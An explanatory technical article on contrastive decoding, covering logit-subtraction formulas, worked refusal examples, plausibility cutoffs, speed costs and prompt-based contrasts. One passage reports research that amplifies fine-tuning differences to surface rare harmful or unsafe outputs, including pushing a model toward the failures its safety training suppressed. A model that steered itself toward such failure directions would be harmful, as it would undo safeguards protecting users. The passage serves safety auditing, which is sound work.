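# Contrastive decoding and contrastive training updates for steering language models

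## What it means to contrast two outputs of a language model

A language model produces text one piece at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further or giving it different instructions, and contrastive methods can strengthen the effect of either. They take predictions made under conditions that favour some behaviour, subtract predictions made under conditions that do not, and amplify the difference. For example, an instruction to be careful might make a model slightly more likely to decline dangerous requests. A developer can measure the shift in the model's predictions by running it with and without the instruction, and can then double that shift.

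### Tokens, logits, prompts and weights

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In an example from *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), the vocabulary splits "unicorn" into two tokens. At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to 1. A program then picks a token, often by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

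Two properties of softmax come up repeatedly. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the division cancels its effect. A given gap between two logits also always produces the same ratio between their probabilities, regardless of the other logits. For example, a token whose logit is 0.69 higher than another's is about twice as likely.

The logits depend on the prompt and the weights. The prompt is the text the model continues. It includes the user's question, any accompanying documents, and often a system prompt. A system prompt is a set of instructions, placed before the user's message, that sets the model's role and rules. The weights are the numbers inside the model, usually billions, that training adjusts. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved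 at one stage of training.

Preference training fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. In the version that *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, people see two answers to the same query and choose the better one. The two answers, with one marked as better, form a preference pair. Training then makes the preferred answers more probable and the others less probable.

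### The general rule

Call the output that favours the wanted behaviour the positive side, and the output that lacks it (or favours its opposite) the negative side. The rule is then:

new logits = positive logits + α × (positive logits − negative logits)

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for choosing tokens, uses this formula to define contrastive decoding. The strength is α. At α = 0 the positive side is unchanged, and at α = 1 the difference between the sides is added to it once. Other papers write the same formula differently. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the negative side and adds γ times the difference, so its γ equals 1 + α.

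Subtracting the negative logits from the positive ones cancels what the two sides share. The two sides usually come from the same model, or from related ones, reading nearly the same text, so most of what goes into a logit, such as grammar and topic, is common to both. If a token's positive logit is s + p and its negative logit is s + n, where s is the shared part, then the difference is p − n and the new logit is s + p + α(p − n). The shared part keeps its ordinary size and only the difference grows with α, so the output can still read as normal language.

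The subtraction cancels only what the two sides share to the same degree. Li and colleagues use this by contrasting a large model with a small one. Both tend to repeat themselves, but the small model does so more, so the subtraction penalises repetition. In their example, the large model gives the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 10%, with much of the rest on words already in the text, such as "Hawaii" and "Honolulu". After the subtraction, "1961" has the highest score by a wide margin.

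Contrasting two outputs also amplifies unintended differences between them. If the prompt that urges caution is also longer and more formal than the other prompt, the difference contains some formality along with the caution, and α multiplies both. The formula does not separate the differences the developer intended from the accidental ones, so the result depends heavily on the contrast set, meaning the prompts, models or examples that produce the two outputs.

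### A worked example

In a simple example, a model might answer or refuse a request, and only three tokens can open its reply. The positive side of the contrast comes from a prompt that urges caution, and the negative side comes from a prompt that does not.

The arithmetic is easier in probabilities. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives an equivalent probability form for a closely related rule, and the same form works for the general rule. Each token's new probability is its positive probability times (positive probability ÷ negative probability) raised to the power α, rescaled so that the new probabilities sum to 1. The logarithm of that quotient is the token's log-ratio.

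| First token | Positive side | Negative side | Positive ÷ negative | Product at α = 1 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 50% | 80% | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 15.5% |
| Sorry | 40% | 10% | 4 | 1.6 | 79.5% |
| The | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 5.0% |

With the cautious prompt alone, "Sure" was still the most likely opening. The contrast puts "Sorry" far ahead because the prompt raised its probability, and the size of that increase now counts for more than the final probability. "The" has the same probability in both outputs, so its log-ratio is zero and the multiplication leaves it unchanged, but its share of the total still falls by half because "Sorry" takes up more of it.

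The positive side gives "Sorry" odds of 0.8 to 1 against "Sure". The contrast multiplies these odds by 6.4, giving 5.12 to 1, and each further unit of α multiplies them by 6.4 again. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, derive the general result that the logarithm of the odds between any two tokens changes linearly with α. They add that this does not generally hold for whole answers. Each token chosen changes the text from which both sides predict the next one.

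The same α can have different effects in different contrasts, so strengths reported in different papers may not be comparable. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 research note by Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, used α = 0.3 in one experiment and α = 20 in another. The larger value still gave coherent text because the two checkpoints were only a few training steps apart, which left little difference to multiply. A token that is improbable on both sides can also have a very large quotient by chance, so many methods add a plausibility cutoff, which discards tokens whose probability on the positive side is too low.

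### Where the difference comes from and where it goes

The two outputs can come from different prompts or different weights. Using two prompts requires no training: the same model runs on the same conversation under different instructions, or with some of the text missing. Sanchez and colleagues point out that image generators must be trained to work without a description, whereas a language model can run on a text with the prompt removed. With two sets of weights, two models run on the same prompt. They might be a large and a small model, a model before and after fine-tuning, or an expert trained or chosen to show the wanted behaviour and an anti-expert trained or chosen to show the unwanted behaviour. The two models need the same list of tokens so that their logits can be matched token by token.

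The difference between two outputs depends on what was varied to produce them. When the prompts differ, it reflects the effect of an instruction, so there is little to amplify if the model barely responds to that instruction. The difference between two checkpoints' outputs reflects everything that the training between them changed, including unintended changes.

A developer can apply the difference between two outputs during generation, to the model's weights, or as a training signal. During generation, a program applies the general rule at every token, so the developer can adjust the strength for each request and restore the original model by switching the method off. This requires a second run of the model for each token, which almost doubles the computation, according to Sanchez and colleagues.

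To build the contrast into a model's weights, the developer subtracts weights instead of outputs. In *weight steering*, as *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes it, the developer first fine-tunes two auxiliary models, in that case one on refusals and one on compliant replies. The developer then takes the difference between their weights, scales it by a chosen coefficient and adds it to the weights of the model being steered. The altered model takes no more compute to run than before. This method only partly follows the general rule, because logits do not change in proportion to weights, so doubling a difference in weights need not double the difference in logits.

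The remaining option is to use the contrast to produce or score examples and then train on them. Direct Large Model Alignment, a method from Wang and colleagues, generates preference data from contrasting pairs of prompts, computes a score with the model itself and then runs an ordinary preference-training algorithm. A difference between prompts can change the weights only through training, because a prompt has no weights to subtract.

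All of this differs from activation steering, which adds vectors to a model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers inside the network, while it runs.

### How the idea developed

The subtraction is older than today's language models. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trace their version to speech recognition in the 1980s. Their problem was dullness. A conversation model trained on film subtitles, given the question "How old are you?", ranked "I don't know" first, with "Twenty-five" well down the list. A reply of that sort is probable after almost any message. They therefore scored each reply by its mutual information with the message, a measure of how much the message raises the reply's probability:

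score = log p(reply given the message) − λ log p(reply)

The negative side is the probability of the reply without any message. For ranking replies, λ corresponds to α/(1 + α), so λ = ½ matches α = 1, and the full measure, λ = 1, is approached only as α goes to infinity. On the subtitle data, a version of this score raised the ratio of distinct word pairs to all generated words from 0.0136 to 0.066. It also raised BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with the wording of real replies, from 1.28 to 1.74.

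Their method also let ungrammatical replies through, a problem that recurred in later work. A reply's probability without the message reflects its fluency as well as its blandness, so the penalty counted against both. They therefore penalised only the first few words, because the opening largely determines what follows and the errors tended to appear late in the sentence.

In 2021 Liu and colleagues applied the subtraction to language models fine-tuned as experts and anti-experts, mainly to reduce toxic text. Contrastive decoding, introduced in 2022, needed no fine-tuning because it contrasted off-the-shelf models of different sizes. The paper that introduced it describes the mutual-information score as a special case in which the same model is used on both sides and is given less of the context on the negative side.

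Versions based on prompts came next. In *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023) tried to reduce translations unrelated to the original. They reasoned that such a translation should be about as probable given a random sentence as given the right one. For the negative side, they used both a random sentence and an instruction to translate into the wrong language. Using both reduced the share of translations that scored extremely low against a reference from 7.3% to 1.2% on one multilingual model. They subtracted probabilities, whereas the general rule subtracts logits, so their method is similar to the rule but not mathematically equivalent.

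Sanchez and colleagues, also in 2023, adapted a technique from image generation to language models. It contrasts a model's output with and without its prompt. They also allowed a negative prompt, which describes what the output should move away from. Wang and colleagues' 2024 method, ROSE, uses "reverse" prompts of this kind to make a chatbot's answers safer.

By 2025 researchers were using the same formula to look for faults. In a note, Goodfire used the model after training as the positive side and the model before training as the negative side, which exaggerates the effects of the training. In one test, Goodfire fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, 5% of it bad, and then asked it an unrelated question about a troubled marriage. Amplification raised the rate of harmful answers from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report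 on the model's testing, has a section on the method. *Diff Mining* (2026), a paper on what fine-tuning changes, cites that section.

Amplification of this kind finds a behaviour but greatly overstates how common it is, as Goodfire acknowledges. Reichherzer and colleagues used it to estimate the true rate. One of their models was fine-tuned to compare secret codes safely, and 2,000 samples would typically show no failure, which leaves the actual rate unknown. They made failures common by pushing the logits back along the direction in which fine-tuning had moved them, measured the failure rate there, and used the token probabilities to calculate the rate for the unamplified model. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling. Here the positive side is the model without the safety training, and the contrast favours the failure.

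## How subtraction changes token probabilities

The general rule changes a model's logits, but the text the model produces depends on probabilities, which the softmax function computes from those logits. Working through the softmax shows how much a given strength changes a token's probability and where the arithmetic can go wrong.

### From logits to probabilities

Under softmax, a token's logit equals the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for every token on that side. Using log-probabilities in place of logits in the general rule thus shifts all the new logits by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Let p+ be a token's probability on the positive side and p− its probability on the negative side. Apart from the shift, the new logit is

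(1 + α) log p+ − α log p−

and raising e to this power gives

new probability ∝ p+ × (p+ ÷ p−)^α

The worked example used this form. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the products still have to be divided by their sum to give probabilities. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form to separate the positive side's prediction, p+, from the correction that the contrast adds.

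The sum of the products also affects which tokens gain probability. In the example with the openings "Sure", "Sorry" and "The", the products at α = 1 add up to 2.0125, so a token gains probability only if its quotient is above 2.0125. A rare fourth token with a quotient of 1.5 would lose probability, even though the cautious prompt had made it more likely. A contrast can therefore suppress a token that the positive side makes more likely, if the positive side raises other tokens more strongly.

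Comparing two tokens removes the sum, because it divides both. For any two tokens u and v,

new log-odds of u against v = positive side's log-odds + α × (log-ratio of u − log-ratio of v)

The log-odds between two tokens are linear in α. They equal the negative side's log-odds at α = −1 and the positive side's at α = 0, and a contrast (α > 0) extrapolates beyond the positive side. For "Sorry" against "Sure", the log-odds reach zero at α = 0.12, where the two tokens are equally likely, so even a weak contrast is enough to change the most likely opening.

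Token probabilities change nonlinearly with α. Reichherzer and colleagues derive how fast a text's log-probability changes with α. For a single token, the rate is its log-ratio minus the average log-ratio of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. This average rises with α because tokens with high log-ratios gain probability. A token's probability can therefore rise at first and fall later. At very large α, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest log-ratio, however improbable it was on the positive side.

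### Converting between published formulas

Several published formulas are the general rule in different notation. *Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the positive logits by 1 + α and subtracts α times the negative logits, which is the same rule with its terms collected. *Less is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a weight ω that equals 1 + α, like the γ of Sanchez and colleagues, so the paper's default ω of 1.5 corresponds to α = 0.5.

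Another common version does differ. *Enhancing Attention with Higher-Order Attention* (2026) scores each token by

log p+ − c log p−

where the paper's own symbol for c is α. The positive side keeps a weight of 1 whatever the value of c. Dividing the general rule's new logits by 1 + α produces exactly this formula, with c = α/(1 + α). Conversely, for any c below 1, α = c/(1 − c).

The division acts as a temperature, a number that divides every logit before softmax. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. The c formula is the general rule at temperature 1 + α, or equivalently 1/(1 − c). Dividing all logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so a program that always takes the top token will write the same text with either formula.

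The two formulas give different results when a program samples tokens at random. In the example, c = 0.5 corresponds to α = 1 at temperature 2, so "Sorry" gets 59.1% instead of the general rule's 79.5%, and "Sure" gets 26.1% instead of 15.5%. The effect is larger on rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01% in both distributions ends up with about 0.005% under the general rule and almost 0.5% under the c formula. Because a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, the extra randomness can lead to many odd word choices. Sampling from the c formula at temperature 1 − c restores the general rule.

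| Score for each token | Used by | Strength α | Built-in temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + α) log p+ − α log p− | Wang and colleagues, Tang and colleagues | α | 1 |
| ω log p+ − (ω − 1) log p− | Yang and colleagues, Sanchez and colleagues (as γ) | ω − 1 | 1 |
| log p+ − c log p−, with c below 1 | *Enhancing Attention with Higher-Order Attention* | c/(1 − c) | 1/(1 − c) |
| log p+ − log p− | Li and colleagues | limit of very large α | no finite value |

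*DEXPERTS* subtracts an anti-expert's logits from an expert's and adds the difference to the logits of a third model. This matches the general rule only if the third model is also the expert.

Some methods add and subtract probabilities instead of logits, as Sennrich and colleagues did for translation, and neither approach can be converted into the other. In the example, adding the difference in probabilities once gives "Sure" 20%, "Sorry" 70% and "The" 10%. Adding it twice would give "Sure" a probability of −10%, which a program would have to replace with zero. The advantage of using probabilities is that very rare tokens stay rare, because a token with almost no probability in either distribution has almost no difference to add. The logit version uses the ratio of the two probabilities, which can be enormous even when both are tiny.

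### Large and small models, and the plausibility cutoff

Li and colleagues encountered these enormous quotients in 2022 when they contrasted large models with small ones. The models had to continue a news article, an encyclopedia entry or a story from its first 32 words. Each large model was paired with the smallest in its family: GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) with GPT-2 small (about 100 million), and OPT-13B with OPT-125M. In the main tests, the small model saw only the last token of the opening words, which made it less coherent, so the contrast subtracted more incoherence.

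Their score is log p+ − log p−, with no strength setting (the α in their paper is the cutoff). The general rule ranks tokens this way when its strength setting is very large. They searched for high-scoring text with beam search, which extends several partial texts at each step and keeps the best, in this case five. For GPT-2 they also ran the small model at temperature 0.5, which doubles its logits, so the score became log p+ − 2 log p−. At that setting, if both models raise a token's log-probability by the same amount, the increases no longer cancel and the token's score falls.

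The log-ratio score can rank implausible tokens too high and obviously correct ones too low. After a passage about Barack Obama's birthplace, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, and the small model gave it 8 in 100 trillion. The log-ratio, 10.6, was the highest of any token and well above that of the correct "1961". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability close to 99%, so its log-ratio is nearly zero and worse continuations score higher.

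The plausibility cutoff prevents both errors. Li and colleagues apply the contrast only to tokens whose probability on the positive side is at least one tenth of the top token's. This removes "NetMessage". It also protects "orn", because when the top token has a probability above about 91%, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so the top token is the only one left.

The same problem appears if the refusal example includes a stray token with a probability of 0.1% under the cautious prompt and 0.0001% without it. The added token lowers the other tokens' combined probability by 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to show in the table.

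| First token | Positive side | Negative side | Product at α = 1 | Without cutoff | With cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 50% | 80% | 0.3125 | 10.4% | 15.5% |
| Sorry | 40% | 10% | 1.6 | 53.1% | 79.5% |
| The | 10% | 10% | 0.1 | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Stray token | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1 | 33.2% | 0% |

The stray token's quotient of 1,000 raises it from one reply in a thousand to one in three, and at α = 2 it would open more than 99% of replies. "Sorry" peaks at about 64% near α = 0.7, then falls as the stray token overtakes it. The top token on the positive side has a probability of 50%, so the cutoff is a tenth of that, or 5%. The cutoff removes the stray token and restores the original result.

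Li and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL without the cutoff. Their main measure, MAUVE, scores how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set written by people, from 0 to 1. Removing the cutoff lowered MAUVE from 0.92 to 0.01. It also raised perplexity, which is high when a language model gives a text a low probability, from about 18 to about 200,000. This was a severe test, because the contrastive score had no separate p+ factor and the small model's logits counted double.

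A moderate α is safer. Under the general rule, "NetMessage" would have a product of about 0.0001 at α = 1. At α = 2, the product would be between 4 and 5, which is higher than any token can have if the two models agree on it. Liu, Dong and colleagues ran their experiments without a cutoff, mostly at strengths of 0.1 and 0.5, and generation still worked. The cutoff is still used at both higher and lower strengths. *MACD* (2026), which contrasts a video with a partly masked copy of it, applies the same cutoff rule.

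With the cutoff, contrastive decoding scored between 0.91 and 0.94 on MAUVE across the three kinds of text, for both GPT-2 XL and OPT-13B. Nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples from the smallest set of most likely tokens covering 95% of the probability, scored between 0.87 and 0.92. Human raters chose the contrastive text as more coherent 2.6 times as often as they chose the nucleus text.

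Differences of a few hundredths on MAUVE mean little, though. In *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, Su and Xu (2022) had four people compare text from contrastive decoding with text from contrastive search, which uses a single model and penalises tokens that resemble earlier ones. The raters preferred contrastive search in 65% to 68.5% of comparisons, although its MAUVE scores were clearly lower. Su and Xu concluded that MAUVE does not accurately reflect human preferences.

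Text quality improved as the size gap between the large and small models widened, and using the same model for both gave very repetitive text. But subtracting a model that only counts three-word sequences, which is far weaker than GPT-2 small, lowered MAUVE to 0.73. Li and colleagues attribute this to the weaker model making different kinds of mistakes, so subtracting them does not remove the large model's faults. They also report that the method did not generalise to summarisation, where both models already produce good text.

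### Tilting each token or the whole text

The rule so far tilts, or reweights, one token at a time. One could also apply the same formula to complete texts:

new probability of a text ∝ P+ × (P+ ÷ P−)^α

Here P+ and P− are the probabilities of the entire text on the two sides. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, but the token version still differs from the whole-text version because it rescales the probabilities after every token.

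Take texts of two tokens. The first is A or B, and both sides consider them equally likely. After A, the second token is X with 90% probability and Y with 10% on the positive side, and the negative side has these the other way round. After B, both sides give X and Y 50% each. The results at α = 1 are:

| Text | Positive side | Negative side | Token rule | Whole-text rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A X | 45% | 5% | 49.9% | 88.9% |
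| A Y | 5% | 45% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| B X | 25% | 25% | 25.0% | 5.5% |
| B Y | 25% | 25% | 25.0% | 5.5% |

Under the token rule, the first token is A half the time because the positive and negative sides give A the same probability. The contrast takes effect only at the second token, where it makes X almost certain if the first token was A. Under the whole-text rule, the first token is A 89% of the time because the full text "A X" is nine times as likely on the positive side as on the negative side.

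The missing factor is the sum of products that the token rule divides by. After A, the products are 8.1 for X and about 0.01 for Y, which add up to 8.11. After B, they add up to 1. Dividing by these sums discards the information that A leads to a continuation the positive side strongly favors. Multiplying by the sums restores it and gives A odds of 8.11 to 1, or a probability of 89%. *PoEM* (2026), a study of combining existing models, gives the general relation: a text's probability under the whole-text rule equals its probability under the token rule, multiplied by the sum at each token and then rescaled.

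*Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) calls the factor a "future correction" and proves that ignoring it gives an exact result only at the last token. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) points out a similar difference for ordinary temperature: raising the probabilities of whole texts to a power is not the same as doing so token by token, because the whole-text version also takes each token's possible continuations into account.

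This could matter for steering a model away from harm. If two openings are equally likely under both distributions but only one tends to lead to the unwanted content, the token rule doesn't affect the choice of opening. It takes effect only once the distributions differ, and by then the model may already have generated the worse opening.

Sampling from the whole-text rule takes a lot of computation, because the sums depend on text that has not been written yet. One approximation is sequential Monte Carlo, which *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) applies to language models. A program writes many partial texts in parallel with the token rule and multiplies each text's weight by the sum at each step. From time to time it redraws the collection in proportion to the weights, copying some texts and dropping others. In the example, about half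 of the texts would begin with A. After the second step, these would have 8.11 times the weight of the others, and redrawing would bring their share to about 89%. The computation grows with the number of texts.

The correction brought little benefit in the experiments that compared results with and without it. *PoEM* multiplies the predictions of several trained models to predict what further reinforcement learning would produce. Reweighting its samples to match the whole-text rule, with 64 responses to each of 16 prompts, barely changed the reward. In all six settings, the corrected version was further from the target than the simple one. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) multiplies a model's answer probabilities across several lines of reasoning. There, the correction mostly changed the wording of the answers, not how well they did the task.

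Neither experiment subtracts an unwanted output, so both are only indirect evidence about contrasts. When the two sides are nearly the same or α is small, the sums stay close to 1 and the two rules give similar results. A strong contrast between very different prompts could behave more like the example.

### The cost of the second prediction

Contrastive decoding requires a second pass through a model for every token and the full set of next-token probabilities from both passes. Reichherzer and colleagues note that these probabilities are available in audits by developers and in audits of models with downloadable weights. Someone who receives only text from an online service cannot use this method.

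The second pass takes time even when the negative model is small. Li and colleagues expected very little overhead, but their small models had between a tenth and a hundredth of the large models' weights. Liu, Dong and colleagues timed passes on a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. An 8-billion-weight Llama model took 6.95 milliseconds, and a 1-billion-weight one took 3.83, more than half the time with an eighth of the weights. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights took 6.52 milliseconds, compared with 8.47 for its 8-billion-weight partner.

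#### Faster drafting

Decoupled Contrastive Decoding speeds up contrastive decoding with speculative decoding. A model has to generate tokens one at a time, but it can score several existing tokens in a single pass. A fast drafter model proposes a few tokens, five in these tests, and the slower models check them together. If the contrast gives a drafted token at least the probability that the drafter gave it, the token stays. Otherwise, it stays with a probability equal to the contrast's probability divided by the drafter's. At the first rejection, the program draws a replacement from the tokens to which the drafter gave less probability than the contrast did. This produces the same distribution of texts as generating each token with the contrast.

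Two earlier methods used the negative model as the drafter, since it has to run anyway. But drafting five tokens this way takes five sequential passes through the negative model, and the proposals come from the distribution that the contrast subtracts. Liu, Dong and colleagues instead use a much lighter drafter, trained to imitate the positive model alone. The negative model runs only during the check, scoring all the drafted tokens in one pass.

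On models with about 8 billion weights, this method was on average 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast as a plain contrast, across three pairs of models, two strengths and four kinds of task. With a 70-billion-weight model, it was about twice as fast. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, drafting a token took about 0.6 milliseconds across the three pairs, compared with 3.5 to 7.4 milliseconds for the earlier methods. The light drafter's proposals passed the check less often, but it produced them so quickly that the method was still faster overall. On the Qwen pair at α = 0.5, the earlier methods were slower than a plain contrast on two of the four tasks, at worst 0.79 times its speed.

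These speedups are relative to a plain contrast, but ordinary generation can use a drafter too. On the Llama pair with α set to zero, the new method ran 1.75 times as fast as a plain contrast on school mathematics problems and 1.45 times as fast on MMLU. The positive model alone, with the same drafter, reached speedups of 2.55 and 1.88 times. The contrast therefore still slows generation when both methods use a drafter, although the new method was faster than ordinary generation without one.

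Liu, Dong and colleagues also tried training the drafter to imitate the contrast itself, and found no consistent gain. This was partly because the contrast usually changes token probabilities only slightly. At 81.1% of positions, the token with the highest contrastive score had a log-ratio between −1 and 1. At α = 0.5, a log-ratio in that range multiplies the token's probability by less than 1.65 before rescaling.

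#### Applying the contrast to fewer tokens

If subtraction barely changes the probabilities at most positions, a program could skip it there. Yang and colleagues apply the contrast only where the positive side is uncertain, as measured by entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. For the negative side, they append "OUTPUT ERROR" to the text so far and run the same model again. This lets both sides share a cache of intermediate results, which saves the model from reprocessing earlier text. Two different prompts would normally need separate caches.

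DeepSeek-R1-7B averaged 61.70 on six sets of questions in general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming with no contrast, 65.19 with the contrast at every token, and 70.98 with the contrast at 21.8% of tokens. Applying the contrast at 21.8% of tokens takes about 1.2 forward passes per token, compared with 2 when it is applied at every token. For Qwen3-32B, applying the contrast at every token lowered the average score from 88.67 to 86.02, while applying it at 13.1% of tokens raised it to 89.67.

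Some of the DeepSeek gain comes from an unusually weak baseline. Always taking the top token made the model repeat itself, and it scored only 29.29% on one set of science questions. A second test averaged eight runs with random sampling on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Qwen3-8B scored 73.75% without the contrast and 78.34% with the contrast at uncertain tokens only. Contrasting only the confident tokens lowered the score to 71.67%, which is more direct evidence that the contrast is harmful there.

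Tang and colleagues also contrast only at uncertain tokens, but the predictions they subtract come from a copy of the reasoning in which placeholders replace the words the model was most confident about. This requires a second cache as large as the first. On the same competition, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 73.75% to 78.75%, which is 12 more correct answers out of 240 (30 problems, eight runs each).

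Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, test the same idea on safety with a different correction. They train a second model to predict how good an answer will be from its first part. At each step, this value model scores the ten most likely next tokens, and the method multiplies each token's probability by e to the power of its score. The formula is the same as for a contrast, except that the score replaces the log-ratio.

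This method computes ten scores per token, so it takes about 10 times the computation of ordinary generation. Steering only the 20% of tokens the model was most uncertain about reduced that to about twice. The answers were then about as good as those from generating eight complete answers and keeping the best, which takes about eight times the computation of ordinary generation. For nearly all models, quality peaked when between 20% and 80% of tokens were steered. Steering randomly chosen tokens worked less well, so the benefit depends on which tokens are steered. Harmful requests needed more steering than ordinary ones because the models were uncertain at more points in their answers.

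These savings are a rough upper limit for contrastive decoding, which needs one extra pass per token instead of ten scores. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in relying on uncertainty, which is that a token the model is confident about can still have large effects on what follows. If a model is nearly certain to open its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure", a program that intervenes only when the model is uncertain won't change that opening. A plausibility cutoff also prevents the change once the probability of "Sure" is above about 91%.

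## Contrasting two prompts given to the same model

To contrast two prompts, a developer needs one model, a positive prompt and a negative prompt. Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PromptCD*, set out the procedure as a loop:

1. Run the model on the positive prompt, the user's message and the reply so far.
2. Run it on the negative prompt, the same message and the same reply so far.
3. Combine the two sets of logits, apply a plausibility cutoff and choose one token.
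4. Append that token to both contexts and start again.

The last step keeps the two sides comparable. If each context were extended with its own most likely tokens, the two replies would soon be about different things, and the difference in logits would reflect the different texts as well as the different prompts. Because the reply is shared, the model often has to continue text on the negative side that it would not have written under that prompt. For instance, once a reply opens with "Sorry, I can't help", the model will probably continue the refusal under either prompt. The contrast then changes little in the rest of the reply, so its main effect may come from a few early tokens.

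### Classifier-free guidance and context-aware decoding

Classifier-free guidance, the 2023 method of Sanchez and colleagues, follows this procedure but omits the prompt from the negative side. At α = 0.5, it raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages, from 73.6% to 81.3%, above the 77.9% that PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, had scored. But all four LLaMA models they tested lost accuracy on three of the nine benchmarks, including one of trivia questions, where LLaMA-7B fell from 56.0% to 52.7%.

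On mathematics problems that required step-by-step reasoning, a small strength α raised accuracy. With a large α, the model still gave answers in the required format, but its reasoning got worse and accuracy fell.

In one of the paper's examples, a system prompt told the assistant GPT4All to respond enthusiastically. It gave a flat summary of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but at α = 4 its answer began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!"

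Bi and colleagues also cite context-aware decoding as one of the earlier methods that change logits during generation. Shi, Han and colleagues published it in 2024 as a way to reduce hallucination (made-up statements).

### Strengthening a system prompt

In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a default system prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", as the negative prompt. They were concerned that training makes chatbots so consistently helpful and articulate that they follow other instructions badly. In their opening example, a model playing a six-year-old still gives the melting point of iron as 1,538 degrees Celsius.

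Dong and colleagues tested five models with downloadable weights on five benchmarks, always taking the top token. One benchmark, IFEval, has instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. They had GPT-4o move these instructions from the user's request into the system prompt. In another benchmark, the model solves school mathematics problems in the role of a weak or a strong student. The table gives percentages at α = 0, 1 and 2, and lower is better for the weak student.

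| Model | Instructions followed (strict accuracy) | Correct answers as a weak student | Correct answers as a strong student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8 → 65.0 → 60.3 | 88.0 → 46.5 → 30.0 | 91.0 → 89.5 → 83.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9 → 68.0 → 61.0 | 91.0 → 31.5 → 11.0 | 92.5 → 90.0 → 75.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3 → 70.4 → 65.6 | 94.5 → 44.5 → 21.5 | 95.0 → 96.5 → 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 → 80.3 → 76.7 | 43.0 → 12.5 → 12.5 | 83.5 → 75.5 → 65.5 |
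| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9 → 81.5 → 73.9 | 19.0 → 13.0 → 10.5 | 89.0 → 88.0 → 81.5 |

At α = 1 every model followed instructions better. Llama gained 8.5 points and the others gained between 1.1 and 2.5. The average gain is 3.1 points, although Dong and colleagues give it as 5.2 in their text. Llama had the second-highest starting accuracy and the weakest model gained 1.2 points, so their table does not support their claim that models with lower starting accuracy benefited most. At α = 2 every model except Llama did worse than with no contrast.

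They then reworded the system prompt to see whether the gains depended on its phrasing. Across five wordings, the gain at α = 1 ranged from 1.2 to 11.6 points, a much wider range than the 5.4 to 7.2 in their text. The contrast did narrow the gap between the best and worst wordings, from about 7 points to 3.6, which supports their claim that it makes phrasing matter less. The wording that worked best without the contrast gave the lowest accuracy with it, so a developer who plans to use a contrast should compare wordings with it switched on.

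The student roles changed far more. Without a contrast, Qwen-2.5-14B got 91% of the problems right when told to play a weak student and 92.5% when told to play a strong one. At α = 2 the weak student's accuracy fell to 11%, but the strong student's also fell, to 75.5%, so some of the errors at that strength probably come from general damage to the model's reasoning. At α = 1 the strong student lost only 2.5 points, while the gap between the two roles grew from 1.5 points to 58.5. The benchmark measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the mistakes resemble those of a real struggling student.

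One value of α can be too weak for one role and too strong for another, as a test of writing style shows. Dong and colleagues asked for essays in the voice of writers aged 6, 12, 18 and 25 and compared each essay's school grade level, estimated by a readability formula, with a target. For Qwen-2.5-14B, the average error fell from 3.36 grades to 1.78 at α = 2. But the essays for the six-year-old were still at about a sixth-grade level, when the target was second grade. With one of the prompts for an 18-year-old, the essays went from 2.4 grades above the target to 2.9 below it. The contrast moves the text away from the default style, and nothing in the contrastive formula stops it at the right level.

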